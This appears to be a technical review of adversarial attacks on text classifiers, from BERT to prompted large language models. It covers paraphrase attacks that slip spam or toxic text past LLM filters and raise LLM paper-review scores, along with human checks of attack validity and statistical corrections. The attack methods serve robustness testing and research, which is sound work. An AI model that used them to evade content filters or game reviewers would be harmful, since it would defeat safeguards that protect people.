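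Additions can also be phrases inside a sentence. Shao, Liu and colleagues (*AdvExpander*, 2020) attacked a BERT model that predicts whether two questions mean the same thing. The model classified two questions about vehicle accessories as equivalent until the attack added "whom I interviewed" after "most people" in both. The questions still mean the same thing, because the added phrase restricts both in the same way.

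AdvExpander uses grammar rules to find places where a sentence can take another clause or descriptive phrase. It keeps the three to five most promising places and uses a generative model to write the additions. It looks for additions that fool the target model by searching the generative model's hidden representation of possible phrases, as attacks on transaction records also do. If several of the resulting texts succeed, it returns the one with the lowest perplexity.

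The table shows BERT's accuracy on pairs of sentences, pairs of questions and IMDB film reviews. In the last row, an attack counts as successful if either method fools the model.

| Attack | Sentence pairs | Question pairs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| AdvExpander | 27.2% | 44.2% | 16.4% |
| TextFooler | 4.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| Either | 0.4% | 23.8% | 8.6% |

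TextFooler was the stronger attack on its own, but AdvExpander fooled BERT on many texts where TextFooler failed, so the two seem to exploit different weaknesses. Shao and colleagues also attacked a film-review classifier that other researchers had trained to withstand word replacement. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 10.0%, compared with 0.4% for an ordinary convolutional network, so the training had helped a little. Under AdvExpander, its accuracy was 6.6%, lower than the ordinary network's 10.9%.

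AdvExpander also preserved the correct answer for question pairs better than TextFooler. People gave the official label to 80.0% of AdvExpander's texts, 71.5% of TextFooler's and 85.0% of the originals. AdvExpander did better even though its successful attacks on BERT lengthened the average sentence pair from about 24 words to 37.

### Rewriting with feedback from the classifier

A large language model can paraphrase text without special training or templates. It can also use the classifier's output to revise a failed attempt. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) presents two procedures that repeat this revision for up to eight rounds and need only the label the target classifier returns.

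In Static Deceptor, a language model rewrites the text and then receives standard feedback on whether the label changed and whether the new text is similar enough to the original. In Dynamic Deceptor, a language model also explains why the target probably chose its label, then turns the explanation into instructions for the next rewrite. In both, a language model rates the similarity from 1 to 10. With GPT-4o, a rewrite had to score at least 7.

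The table gives the success rates when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was both attacker and target. The researchers started with 100 texts for each task, or 300 for the second spam collection, and attacked those that GPT-4o had classified correctly.

| Task | Static Deceptor | Dynamic Deceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 25.3% | 51.5% |
| Second spam collection | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| False political statements | 63.1% | 65.5% |
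| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 92.0% | 96.8% |

The static version cost 1.5 cents per text and the dynamic one 7 cents. The extra steps doubled the success rate for spam text messages but made little difference elsewhere.

The highest success rates are the least convincing, because a rewrite can get a tweet past the classifier by making it inoffensive. In one of the paper's examples, the instructions were to remove any hateful or offensive language. The classifier may well be right to accept the result, in which case it isn't an adversarial example. Rewriting a false political statement also changed its meaning. The original said a congressman "is responsible for" a loan guarantee, while the rewrite said he "supported" it.

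Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that some rewrites softened the original, and they had no human raters check whether the meaning was preserved. The spam results are more believable, because a scam message can be reworded politely and still be a scam. But some spam rewrites replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders, which a spammer would have to fill in again.

The same approach works on systems that give a score instead of a label. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) applies it to language models that review scientific papers. The attack rewrites only the abstract. At each step, an attacking language model writes eight paraphrases, and the reviewing model scores the paper eight times with each one. The attacking model is given the average scores before it writes the next eight. After 32 steps and 2,048 reviews, the attack keeps the abstract with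 the highest score.

For each of five conferences, Kaneko tested 128 papers that the conference had not accepted and the reviewing models had scored low. The reviewing models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. On ICLR's 0-to-10 scale, the attack raised the average score from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the attacking model and what it was given to read. The same number of paraphrases written without feedback raised the average only to 4.6.

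Some of the gain could be luck, because the attack keeps the highest of many noisy scores. But luck would not explain the part of the gain that carried over to other reviewing models. Across the five conferences, the original papers averaged 2.7, while abstracts optimized for one reviewing model scored between 3.2 and 3.8 with the others.

Automatic filters removed paraphrases that were too different from the original or much less fluent. Three doctoral students then compared 64 paraphrased abstracts with the originals, on a scale where 2 meant identical meaning. Their average ratings were 1.7 to 1.8, about the same as for ordinary paraphrases. The higher scores therefore had little to do with changes in the papers' claims.

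### People and a language model on the same task

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people and a language model attack a classifier trained to tell truthful accounts of personal events from deceptive ones, which it did with 78% accuracy. The attackers had to make a truthful account look deceptive, or a deceptive one look truthful, while keeping its meaning and roughly its length.

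The researchers recruited 330 people to rewrite one account each and had Llama 3.3 make 330 attacks. The classifier had labelled all the original accounts correctly with at least 80% confidence. An attacker had up to ten attempts and saw the label and confidence after each. After exclusions, 223 human attacks and 278 Llama attacks remained.

| Goal | People: success | Llama 3.3: success |
|---|---|---|
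| Make a deceptive account look truthful | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truthful account look deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People adjusted their wording to the goal. For example, they used more words about thinking when they wanted a true account to look false, and fewer when they wanted a false account to look true. Llama used fewer such words in both cases, which made its rewrites look truthful whatever the instructions were.

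The researchers also asked Llama to paraphrase the accounts, without mentioning deception, to measure the effect of rewriting alone. After one attempt, 35.4% of the deceptive accounts were classified as truthful, compared with 53.8% after the first attempt with the adversarial instructions. Much of the effect therefore came from paraphrasing itself. Without this comparison, a tester may attribute failures to the adversarial instructions that any paraphrase would cause.

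To check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, 349 other people rated how realistically each text followed from a three-sentence summary of the original account. Llama's rewrites scored as well as the originals, but the human ones scored worse, so the researchers removed the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, about 24%. The human success rates therefore cover only the more faithful rewrites. The check could also miss changes to details that the summary left out.

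The study's main comparison used only one target classifier and one attacking model, Llama 3.3. That model dates from 2024, although it did better than the newer Gemma 4 when the researchers were choosing an attacker. It is unclear whether stronger models would also fail to make true accounts look deceptive.

### The cost of judging meaning

Because a rewrite can change dozens of words at once, these attacks often need few queries. TextFooler needed over a thousand queries for an average film review, while Static and Dynamic Deceptor stop after eight rounds and the attackers in the deception study had ten attempts. The attack on paper reviewing needs far more because it averages eight noisy scores for every candidate. Human attackers are slower and more expensive than GPT-4o. In the deception study, they took a median of 26 minutes per account at £9 an hour, or about £4, while GPT-4o's rewrites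 cost a few cents.

The harder part is judging whether the meaning is the same. A word-replacement attack can compare the old word with the new one, but after a rewrite someone has to compare the whole texts. A language model can do this with little effort, but a poor judge can distort the results. Sultana and colleagues used Llama-3-70B as attacker, target and judge, and Static Deceptor seemed to succeed more often than Dynamic Deceptor on spam text messages (74.0% against 63.5%). When they read the rewrites, they found that many of Static Deceptor's successes were short fragments of the original messages, which Llama had still rated as highly similar.

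## Checking that the changed text keeps its label

When an edit turns "good" into "bad", the classifier is right to change its answer, so a test should not count the edit as a successful attack.

Attacks change the correct label more often than chance would suggest, because a search for edits that change the prediction will also find edits that change the correct answer, and a good classifier responds to those. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which people tried to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing words. Of the failed attempts, 90% kept their original sentiment, compared with 58% of the successful ones.

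Keeping the label is not the same as keeping the meaning. "The soup was cold" and "The waiter was rude" mean different things, but both are complaints. The opposite can also happen, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out. If a classifier has to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. (Bank records need a different kind of check, based on which transactions a client could actually make.)

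### Automatic checks and where they fail

Reading every changed text takes time, so researchers often use software to check them. *Q-FAKER* (2025) presents an attack on detectors of spam, toxicity and disinformation, and measures the quality of the changed texts by sentence similarity, perplexity and the number of added grammar errors. None of these measures directly shows whether the label has changed.

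Morris and colleagues illustrate the limits of **edit distance** with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" takes four character edits and gives the line a different meaning. Changing "compare" to "conpp$haaare" takes six, but a reader can still work out the original.

**Sentence similarity** can miss a change in meaning. TextFooler checks it, yet changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The check can also score text with typos too low, even though people can usually still understand it. In the AG News tests in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, the average similarity was 0.78 for DeepWordBug's misspelled texts and 0.97 for BAE's word replacements.

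Sentence encoders also make mistakes, and *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) examines direct attacks on the checks. An ordinary attack also exploits these mistakes to some extent by accident. If it tries hundreds of candidates and keeps only those above a similarity threshold, some will pass because the encoder overrated their similarity to the original.

**Grammar checkers** such as LanguageTool apply thousands of rules and are good at catching clumsy replacements. In 3,115 texts, TextFooler and the genetic attack raised the number of errors like "a grates" from 20 to 294. But a grammatical edit can still change the meaning. For example, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", which removes the criticism.

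**Perplexity** should be low for both "The service was quick" and "The service was slow", because both are ordinary sentences. Misspelling "quick" would raise the perplexity without changing the label.

**A language model used as a judge** can compare the meanings of two texts directly, but it may accept a paraphrase that few people would understand. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on models that mark an object in a picture from a user's description. One attack replaced "the sauce" with a long phrase beginning "the component that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish". The judges accepted the replacement, although it could equally mean oil or dressing.

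The researchers labelled 310 such pairs by hand. With a simple prompt, the language model Qwen3-32B accepted 96% of the valid paraphrases, but only 48% of the paraphrases it accepted were valid. This was partly because the standard for validity ruled out any change to capitals or final punctuation. Using detailed instructions, a separate punctuation check and a minimum sentence similarity raised the share of accepted paraphrases that were valid to 67%, but lowered the share of valid paraphrases that were accepted to 85%.

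A more recent comparison is more encouraging. It uses Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

κ measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. If they agree on 80% of texts and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether 150 rewrites kept the original meaning. The model agreed with each person (κ = 0.68 and 0.64) about as much as the two people agreed with each other (κ = 0.63).

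That result may not carry over to other texts or tasks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language-model judges could do little better than chance at recognizing harmful outputs. A tester who uses a language model as a judge should first compare its answers with people's on a sample from the same test.

### Setting the thresholds from human ratings

Morris and colleagues tested whether stricter automatic checks could bring attacks into line with human judgement. Ten crowd workers saw each original text beside its changed version and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both below 4 ("agree").

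The researchers then looked for thresholds at which people would agree on average. They chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the old and new words and 0.98 between the old and new sentences. They also rejected any edit that increased the number of errors LanguageTool found. The table shows how often TextFooler fooled BERT before and after these changes.

| Texts | Original checks | Stricter checks |
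|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short movie reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

One attack that survived replaced "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". The word threshold caused most of the drop in the success rate. Removing it raised the rate again to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check made almost no difference.

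The stricter attack probably misses many texts that would count as adversarial examples for a sentiment classifier, so its results don't show that only about a tenth of TextFooler's original successes were valid. A strict threshold removes good replacements as well as bad ones, and in the tests by Berger and colleagues a threshold of 0.9 left most words with none. The raters also judged meaning, not sentiment, and a review can lose some of its meaning while remaining clearly positive or negative.

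### What readers made of the changed texts

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label reviews of up to 50 words. Some reviews were unchanged, and others had been altered by one of nine word-level attacks. All the altered reviews had fooled a sentiment classifier. Readers gave the official label to 88.8% of the unchanged reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones.

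The table covers six of the attacks. Labels chosen at random would match the official labels about half the time. The meaning score is the average rating from 1 (not preserved) to 4 (preserved).

| Attack | Official label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 21.4% | not applicable |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
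| Particle swarm with HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

Readers suspected texts from BAE and CLARE less often than texts from the other four attacks. But BAE's and CLARE's texts also lost their original label most often, probably because a language model can suggest antonyms that read fluently. TextFooler's awkward synonyms looked more suspicious but usually left the sentiment clear.

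BAE did much worse here than in its own paper, where 84% to 85% of texts kept their label. The sample may explain part of the difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues included similar numbers of lightly and heavily edited texts, with up to 40% of the words changed, and an attack may not normally produce that mix. However, they found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether readers kept the label, so limiting the number of edits may not solve the problem.

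They also found that LanguageTool, a grammar checker, detected errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, while readers who saw the reviews alongside the originals said the attacks had added errors to 40.6%.

#### The attack that changed most labels

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) presents a gradient-based attack that chooses which words to change and their replacements at the same time. It takes candidate replacements from a masked language model and uses WordNet to remove antonyms. On short movie reviews, it fooled BERT 93.5% of the time, and its texts had the lowest perplexity of the eight attacks compared.

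Four people then labelled 100 reviews that both TextGrad and BAE had successfully attacked. On average, they gave the original label to only 43.5% of TextGrad's versions and 39.75% of BAE's. Since there were only two labels, they agreed with the classifier's supposedly wrong answer on the other 56.5% of TextGrad's versions.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* cites the 56.5% as the share of attacks that changed a sentence's meaning. But Hou and colleagues asked only about sentiment, so the share that changed the meaning in some way could be higher.

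#### Misspellings and recent attacks

Character changes preserved labels much better in the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues. Crowd workers classified 600 news items, half of which HotFlip had changed to fool a classifier. At least three people labelled each item. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unchanged items and 85.71% on the changed ones. HotFlip's rule against turning one known word into another probably helped.

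Newer attacks still need such checks. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a competition entry that did well on automatic measures, but human judges found that only 7% of its texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The authors suspect that many of the changes in meaning came from words suggested by a masked language model, and much of the nonsense from deleting words. The judges saw texts from only one data set, and 96% of those texts came from attacks on a model trained to resist attacks. Such a model may leave an attacker with few valid options, so more texts could keep their meaning in attacks on an ordinary model.

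### Correcting the success rate

A tester can correct for invalid texts by multiplying the reported success rate by the share of successful texts that kept their label. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 texts correctly and an attack changes its answer on 900 of them. If 56.5% of those 900 texts no longer have their original label, as in the sample by Hou and colleagues, about 392 valid adversarial examples remain, and the success rate falls from 90% to 39%.

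This estimate is rough because a sample of 100 texts has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points either way, so the corrected rate could be between about 30% and 48%. Hou and colleagues also chose only reviews on which two attacks had both succeeded, and these may not be typical.

Another problem is that people don't always agree with the official labels even when a text is unchanged. Hou and colleagues did not include unchanged reviews, so the size of this effect in their study is unknown. Dyrmishi and colleagues did include them, which makes a further correction possible. Let *e* be the share of unchanged reviews on which readers disagree with the official label, and *v* the share of altered reviews that truly kept their label. If readers make mistakes equally often on both kinds of review, then

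agreement on altered reviews = *v*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *v*)*e*.

The last part covers reviews whose correct label has changed but to which readers mistakenly give the old label. With *e* = 11.2% and an agreement of 71.9%, *v* is about 78%. The attacks therefore changed the correct label of about 22% of the reviews, not the 28% implied by the raw agreement. In the example with 900 successes, about 704 would remain, for a success rate of 70%. Readers may make more mistakes on garbled text, which would make *v* higher still.

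A corrected rate can make the classifier look more robust than it is, because many attacks stop at the first text that changes the prediction. If that text is invalid, a longer search might have found a valid one. The 39% includes only the valid examples that this attack found, and a better attack could find more.

### Does the change have to go unnoticed?

Some researchers also want adversarial texts to look natural, just as adversarial changes to images can be invisible. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that a phishing email with odd vocabulary is little threat if the recipient becomes suspicious. In their study, readers suspected 60.3% of the altered reviews, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

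Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, disagree that imperceptibility should be a general requirement. They argue that security research should start from what real attackers want, and they offer a simple rule-based attack that meets those aims. They also released Advbench, a collection of data sets for security tasks. A spammer, for example, needs enough people to be able to read the message and follow the link, even if some readers notice that the text has been altered.

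Someone who wants to get an insult past a filter has even less reason to hide the edits, because an obviously misspelled insult still offends. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared PDF. People who download it know that someone altered it to avoid detection, but they don't mind as long as they can read it.

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, accept that visible changes do not always matter to an attacker, but give fake reviews and phishing as cases where suspicion does. They also argue that suspicion comes in degrees. A reader may take "gaced" for an ordinary typo of "graced", but "usa childish comedies" is a much stranger way to write "american teen comedies". They collected graded ratings of suspicion and trained a model to predict them. An attacker can use this model to choose less suspicious edits.

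Dyrmishi and colleagues also say that the right criteria depend on the attacker's situation, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Naturalness should count when the attack has to deceive a person as well as a classifier. But even if the attacker doesn't care about being noticed, the changed text still has to serve the attacker's purpose.

A text can also look altered and still have an obvious label. In the data from Morris and colleagues, one text altered by TextFooler describes a film as "restrained by its predictable conspiring and paper lean favours qualities". Seven out of ten people said that a computer had altered the text, but it is still hard to read as praise. This example could be useful to a company that wants to know when its classifier fails.

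### A procedure for human checking

The following procedure combines practices from these studies.

1. Draw a random sample of the successful attacks, with at least 100 texts if possible, and add the same number of unchanged texts. Use different originals for the two groups so that nobody sees both versions of a text at this stage.
2. Shuffle the texts and hide the official labels, the classifier's answers and the name of the attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues also avoided the term "adversarial example" and did not tell readers how the attacks chose replacement words.
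3. Ask for the label before anything else. Include an "unclear" option, because someone forced to choose between positive and negative will sometimes match the official label by luck. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), people checking reading-comprehension questions could leave the answer blank if they thought that the text no longer contained one.
4. If the attack must also deceive people, ask next whether the text looks computer-altered. Asking this earlier could make readers concentrate on odd words instead of the overall message.
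5. If the meaning matters as well as the label, show the two versions side by side at the end. Ask whether the changes preserve the meaning, not how similar the texts are. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things.
6. Have at least three people label each text, and include a few easy texts to identify careless raters. Alternatively, two people can label everything and a third can settle their disagreements, as in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*
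7. Report how often people gave the official label to unchanged and changed texts, along with their agreement with one another, such as Cohen's κ for two raters. Give the success rate before and after correction, and count "unclear" texts separately.

Human ratings of short texts are inexpensive. Morris and colleagues paid 6 cents for each comparison of two passages in 2020. At that price, ten ratings for each of 200 texts would cost $120.

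## Testing a large language model used as a classifier

Most of the classifiers described so far were trained on thousands of labelled examples of one task. A company can now skip this training by writing an instruction, such as "Is this review positive or negative? Answer in one word", adding the review, and treating a large language model's reply as the label. Swapping letters and words still works against such a classifier, but the tester may have to estimate the class scores and has to separate the effect of an edit from ordinary variation in the replies.

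### The label is the next token

A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose that after a positive review it assigns 62% to "positive", 31% to "negative" and 7% to all other tokens combined. An attacker can use the first two numbers as class scores, and Charmer can compute its margin from them.

The model's input consists of an opening instruction, the text to classify and often a closing line such as "Answer:". In its language-model tests, *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* allows Charmer to edit only the text to classify. This matches what a real attacker can do, since a spammer writes the email but not the filter's instruction. Editing the instruction could also change the task and therefore the correct answer.

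The remaining 7% can also affect the results. If the model replies "mixed", a tester who counts this as an error will report more successful attacks than one who asks again, so it is best to decide how to handle such replies before the test.

### Estimating hidden scores

Many commercial services return only the reply, without probabilities, but an attacker can still estimate the probabilities if the replies vary. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, and that a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely token.

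If a model answers "positive" in 14 of 20 runs on the same text, the estimated score is 14/20 = 0.70. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.10.

This is too imprecise to detect small effects. Suppose an edit lowers the true score from 0.70 to 0.60. The attacker needs about 180 runs of each text for that drop to be twice its standard error. Even with 20 runs per text, a 220-query attack would require 4,400 queries.

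Noisy scores also mislead a search that keeps the best of many candidates. Suppose 50 edits have no effect, so every edited text still has a true score of 0.70. With 20 runs per text, there is a 58% chance that at least one text gets "positive" nine times or fewer and looks like a successful attack. The attacker should therefore run the chosen text again and ignore the runs that led to its selection.

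*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) gets scores more efficiently by asking the model how confident it is. For film reviews and news, the attack first asks the model for 20 guesses at the label, then asks in a second request how confident it is in each guess, from "Highest" to "Lowest". The attack turns these words into numbers from 5 to 1, adds them up for each class along with some small constants, and uses each class's share of the total as its score.

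The attack then picks up to five words at random, tries synonyms for each, and keeps the synonyms that lower the score of the current class. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, it succeeded more often than an earlier label-only attack and needed fewer queries. The attack can work even if the stated confidence is inaccurate, as long as it tends to fall when the model gets closer to changing its answer.

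### Labels that flip by chance

A model can also give identical text different labels on different runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often this happened when language models evaluated answers.

| Model | Verdicts that flipped, temperature 1 | Verdicts that flipped, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

A temperature of zero reduces verdict flips but doesn't eliminate them, probably because of small rounding differences and the way a service processes several requests together. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4.1-mini gave varying verdicts on only 7 of 29 questions, but on one of them the flip rate reached 50%.

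*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) helps to explain this pattern. It reports that token probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed across repeated runs of the same computation, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied considerably. An attack pushes a text's probabilities into this middle range, so its results are especially likely to include chance flips.

For this reason a tester should rerun the unchanged texts as well as the altered ones. Suppose a model labels 500 texts correctly at first. It then mislabels 150 in one run of the altered versions and 30 in one rerun of the originals. The edits account for about 120 errors, so the attack's success rate is about 24% instead of 30%.

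If a search stops at the first wrong label, a longer search is more likely to succeed by chance. If a borderline text has a 3% chance of a wrong label on each run, 100 runs of the unchanged text will produce at least one wrong label about 95% of the time. An attack with 100 queries could therefore "succeed" on this text without changing anything that matters. Testers can avoid this by giving the original and final texts the same number of fresh runs and counting a success only if the majority label differs.

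### Searched attacks on language models

The Charmer experiments included Llama 2-Chat 7B, a 2023 model with about 60 times as many parameters as the paper's BERT model. The attack again edited characters. Llama was slow to run, so the researchers used only Charmer-Fast and first masked each token in turn to find the most important ones. The tasks were to decide whether a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE).

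| Attack | SST-2: success | SST-2: edits | QNLI: success | QNLI: edits | RTE: success | RTE: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer-Fast | 95.47% | 2.55 | 93.51% | 2.40 | 97.10% | 1.68 |
| TextFooler | 85.79% | 20.91 | 64.04% | 18.03 | 86.41% | 8.92 |
| BERT-Attack | 57.86% | 12.05 | 60.30% | 14.07 | 90.78% | 8.77 |
| DeepWordBug | 50.82% | 5.24 | 49.93% | 3.86 | 50.97% | 2.67 |

Llama 2's extra parameters gave little protection. Against BERT, Charmer-Fast succeeded on 100% of the film reviews with an average of 1.74 edits, and it needed less than one extra edit per review against Llama 2. On RTE, it succeeded more often against Llama 2 than against BERT, where its success rate was 89.55%. However, Charmer-Fast had access to the label probabilities, and an attacker who sees only replies would need one of the workarounds above.

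*Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) compares word and character attacks on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ALBERT and XLNet. All five were trained to classify film reviews, so despite the paper's title, the results don't cover prompted models. The table gives the range across the five.

| Attack | Misclassified | Words changed | Queries |
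|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack (words) | 80–100% | 2.4–3.1 | 85–135 |
| Typos | 50–90% | 1.6–1.8 | 339–381 |
| Words from a fixed checklist | 10–40% | about 1.1 | about 2 |

The typo attack changed fewer words than BERT-Attack but took about three to four times as many queries. Many of those queries probably come from the search, because this attack, by Pruthi and colleagues, tries every permitted typo. All 15 misclassification rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests a very small sample, perhaps ten reviews per model. The differences between individual models therefore mean little.

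*PivotAttack* provides more recent results on prompted models, for an attacker who sees only labels and has 100 queries per text. The attack searches for a small set of words that is enough to keep the label unchanged. To do this, it keeps a few words fixed, hides others at random and checks how often the label stays the same. In the review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" and "character" was enough to preserve the label. The attack then replaces the words in the set with near-synonyms.

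| Target model | Yelp reviews | Yahoo topics | Short movie reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | 9.7% | 39.7% | 47.5% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the task | 3.9% | 46.2% | 32.1% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | 16.1% | 93.5% | 44.1% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 3, prompted | 39.8% | 88.7% | 62.2% | 34.9% |

The two Qwen rows are for the same model used in different ways, and the attack succeeded more often against the prompted version on all four data sets. This may be because a model that hasn't been trained on the task separates the classes less clearly, particularly when topics overlap. A company that replaces a trained classifier with a prompt should therefore repeat the test, even if the new model is more capable.

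These targets were already old by 2026 standards, since Gemma 3 came out in 2025 and Qwen2.5 in 2024. *SEP-Attack* (2026), which crafts adversarial texts using substitute models, tested them on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. Nobody appears to have published an attack that searches for character or word edits against the leading models of 2026 used as classifiers, so their worst-case accuracy on such edits is unknown.

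### How newer models cope with random damage

More is known about random errors, though here too mostly for models from 2024 and 2025. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families in 12 languages. A program simulated typing errors on each language's keyboard, including hits on neighbouring keys, dropped letters, and swaps of letters typed by different hands. It added more typos to longer words and none to numbers or the instruction.

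The table shows the accuracy of the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. In the classification task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The "random keys" columns give results for the same kinds of typo, made without regard to the keyboard layout.

| Typos per 100 words | Classification: realistic typos | Classification: random keys | School maths: realistic typos | School maths: random keys |
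|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.8% | 56.3% | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| 40 | 49.3% | 48.8% | 42.7% | 26.0% |
| 70 | 43.2% | 40.7% | 38.8% | 12.0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that classification is fairly robust compared with maths. Ten typos per 100 words hardly affected the Qwen models' classification. But guessing among three classes gives 33% accuracy, and going from 10 to 70 realistic typos removed more than half of this Gemma model's accuracy above that level.

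The effect of typos also depended on the language. Averaged over all tasks, ten typos per 100 words slightly raised Gemma's English score, from 56.4 to 57.5, but lowered its Russian score from 57.3 to 50.5. Qwen's score in Bengali fell from 38.3 to 31.6. A tester who checks only English could miss most of the drop in scores. Adding more worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy but did not reduce the loss from typos.

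#### Noise after every character

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) damaged the text much more heavily, inserting one to three invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark. With one insertion per character, "the" becomes six tokens, half of them noise. The table shows accuracy on school maths problems. In "thinking" mode, the model reasons at length before it answers.

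| Model | Clean | One insertion | Three insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 94.1% | 43.4% | 2.6% |

The length of the input made a large difference. When the researchers put a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem, Qwen3-30B without thinking still solved 93.2% of the clean problems, but only 5.2% with one insertion per character. Telling the same model in the prompt to remove the noise raised its accuracy on the original problems from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example raised it to 78.8%. These results are for maths problems and don't translate directly into classification accuracy, because a classifier may need less of the text to be readable.

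#### Splitting the same text differently

A misspelling harms BERT partly because it breaks a familiar word into fragments. To test fragmentation alone, Zhuo and colleagues gave models clean maths problems with every character as a separate token. Accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B and from 93.6% to 88.3% for Llama 3.1-70B. Small models lost much more. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. For the larger models, most of the harm in the insertion test therefore came from the noise rather than the loss of whole-word tokens.

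The type of noise can change this. Inserting a visible "A" after every character cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B to 3.2%, because the tokenizer often merged the "A" with a neighbouring letter. When the researchers forced the tokenizer to keep the characters separate, inserting one "A" after each character no longer reduced accuracy by an unusual amount.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, studied less extreme splits, such as "prob" and "able" for "probable". They found that OLMo-2 7B gradually learned during training to treat different splits of a text alike. On programming problems, its results with unusual splits improved along with its ordinary results, especially when it began learning to follow instructions. It still failed more often with unusual splits, although it solved a few problems only with them.

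An outside attacker can rarely use this weakness directly, because a service receives text and splits it with its own tokenizer. A tester can use it for diagnosis, because the text stays identical byte for byte, so any lasting difference in accuracy must come from how it is split into tokens.

### Why random tests miss the worst case

A random test measures how often a typical edit causes an error, while an adversarial search looks for any edit that does. Suppose a model labels every review correctly, but each review allows 1,000 different one-letter edits and 10 of them flip the label. The model's expected accuracy is 99% if each review gets one random edit, and 0% if an attacker can try all 1,000.

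Published results on Gemma 3 show a similar contrast. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, ten typos per 100 words lowered the average score of the largest Gemma model tested by 3.7%. *PivotAttack* succeeded on 62.2% of short movie reviews, and its successful attacks changed an average of 4.8% of the words. The tasks and the kinds of edit differ, so the gap isn't due to the search alone.

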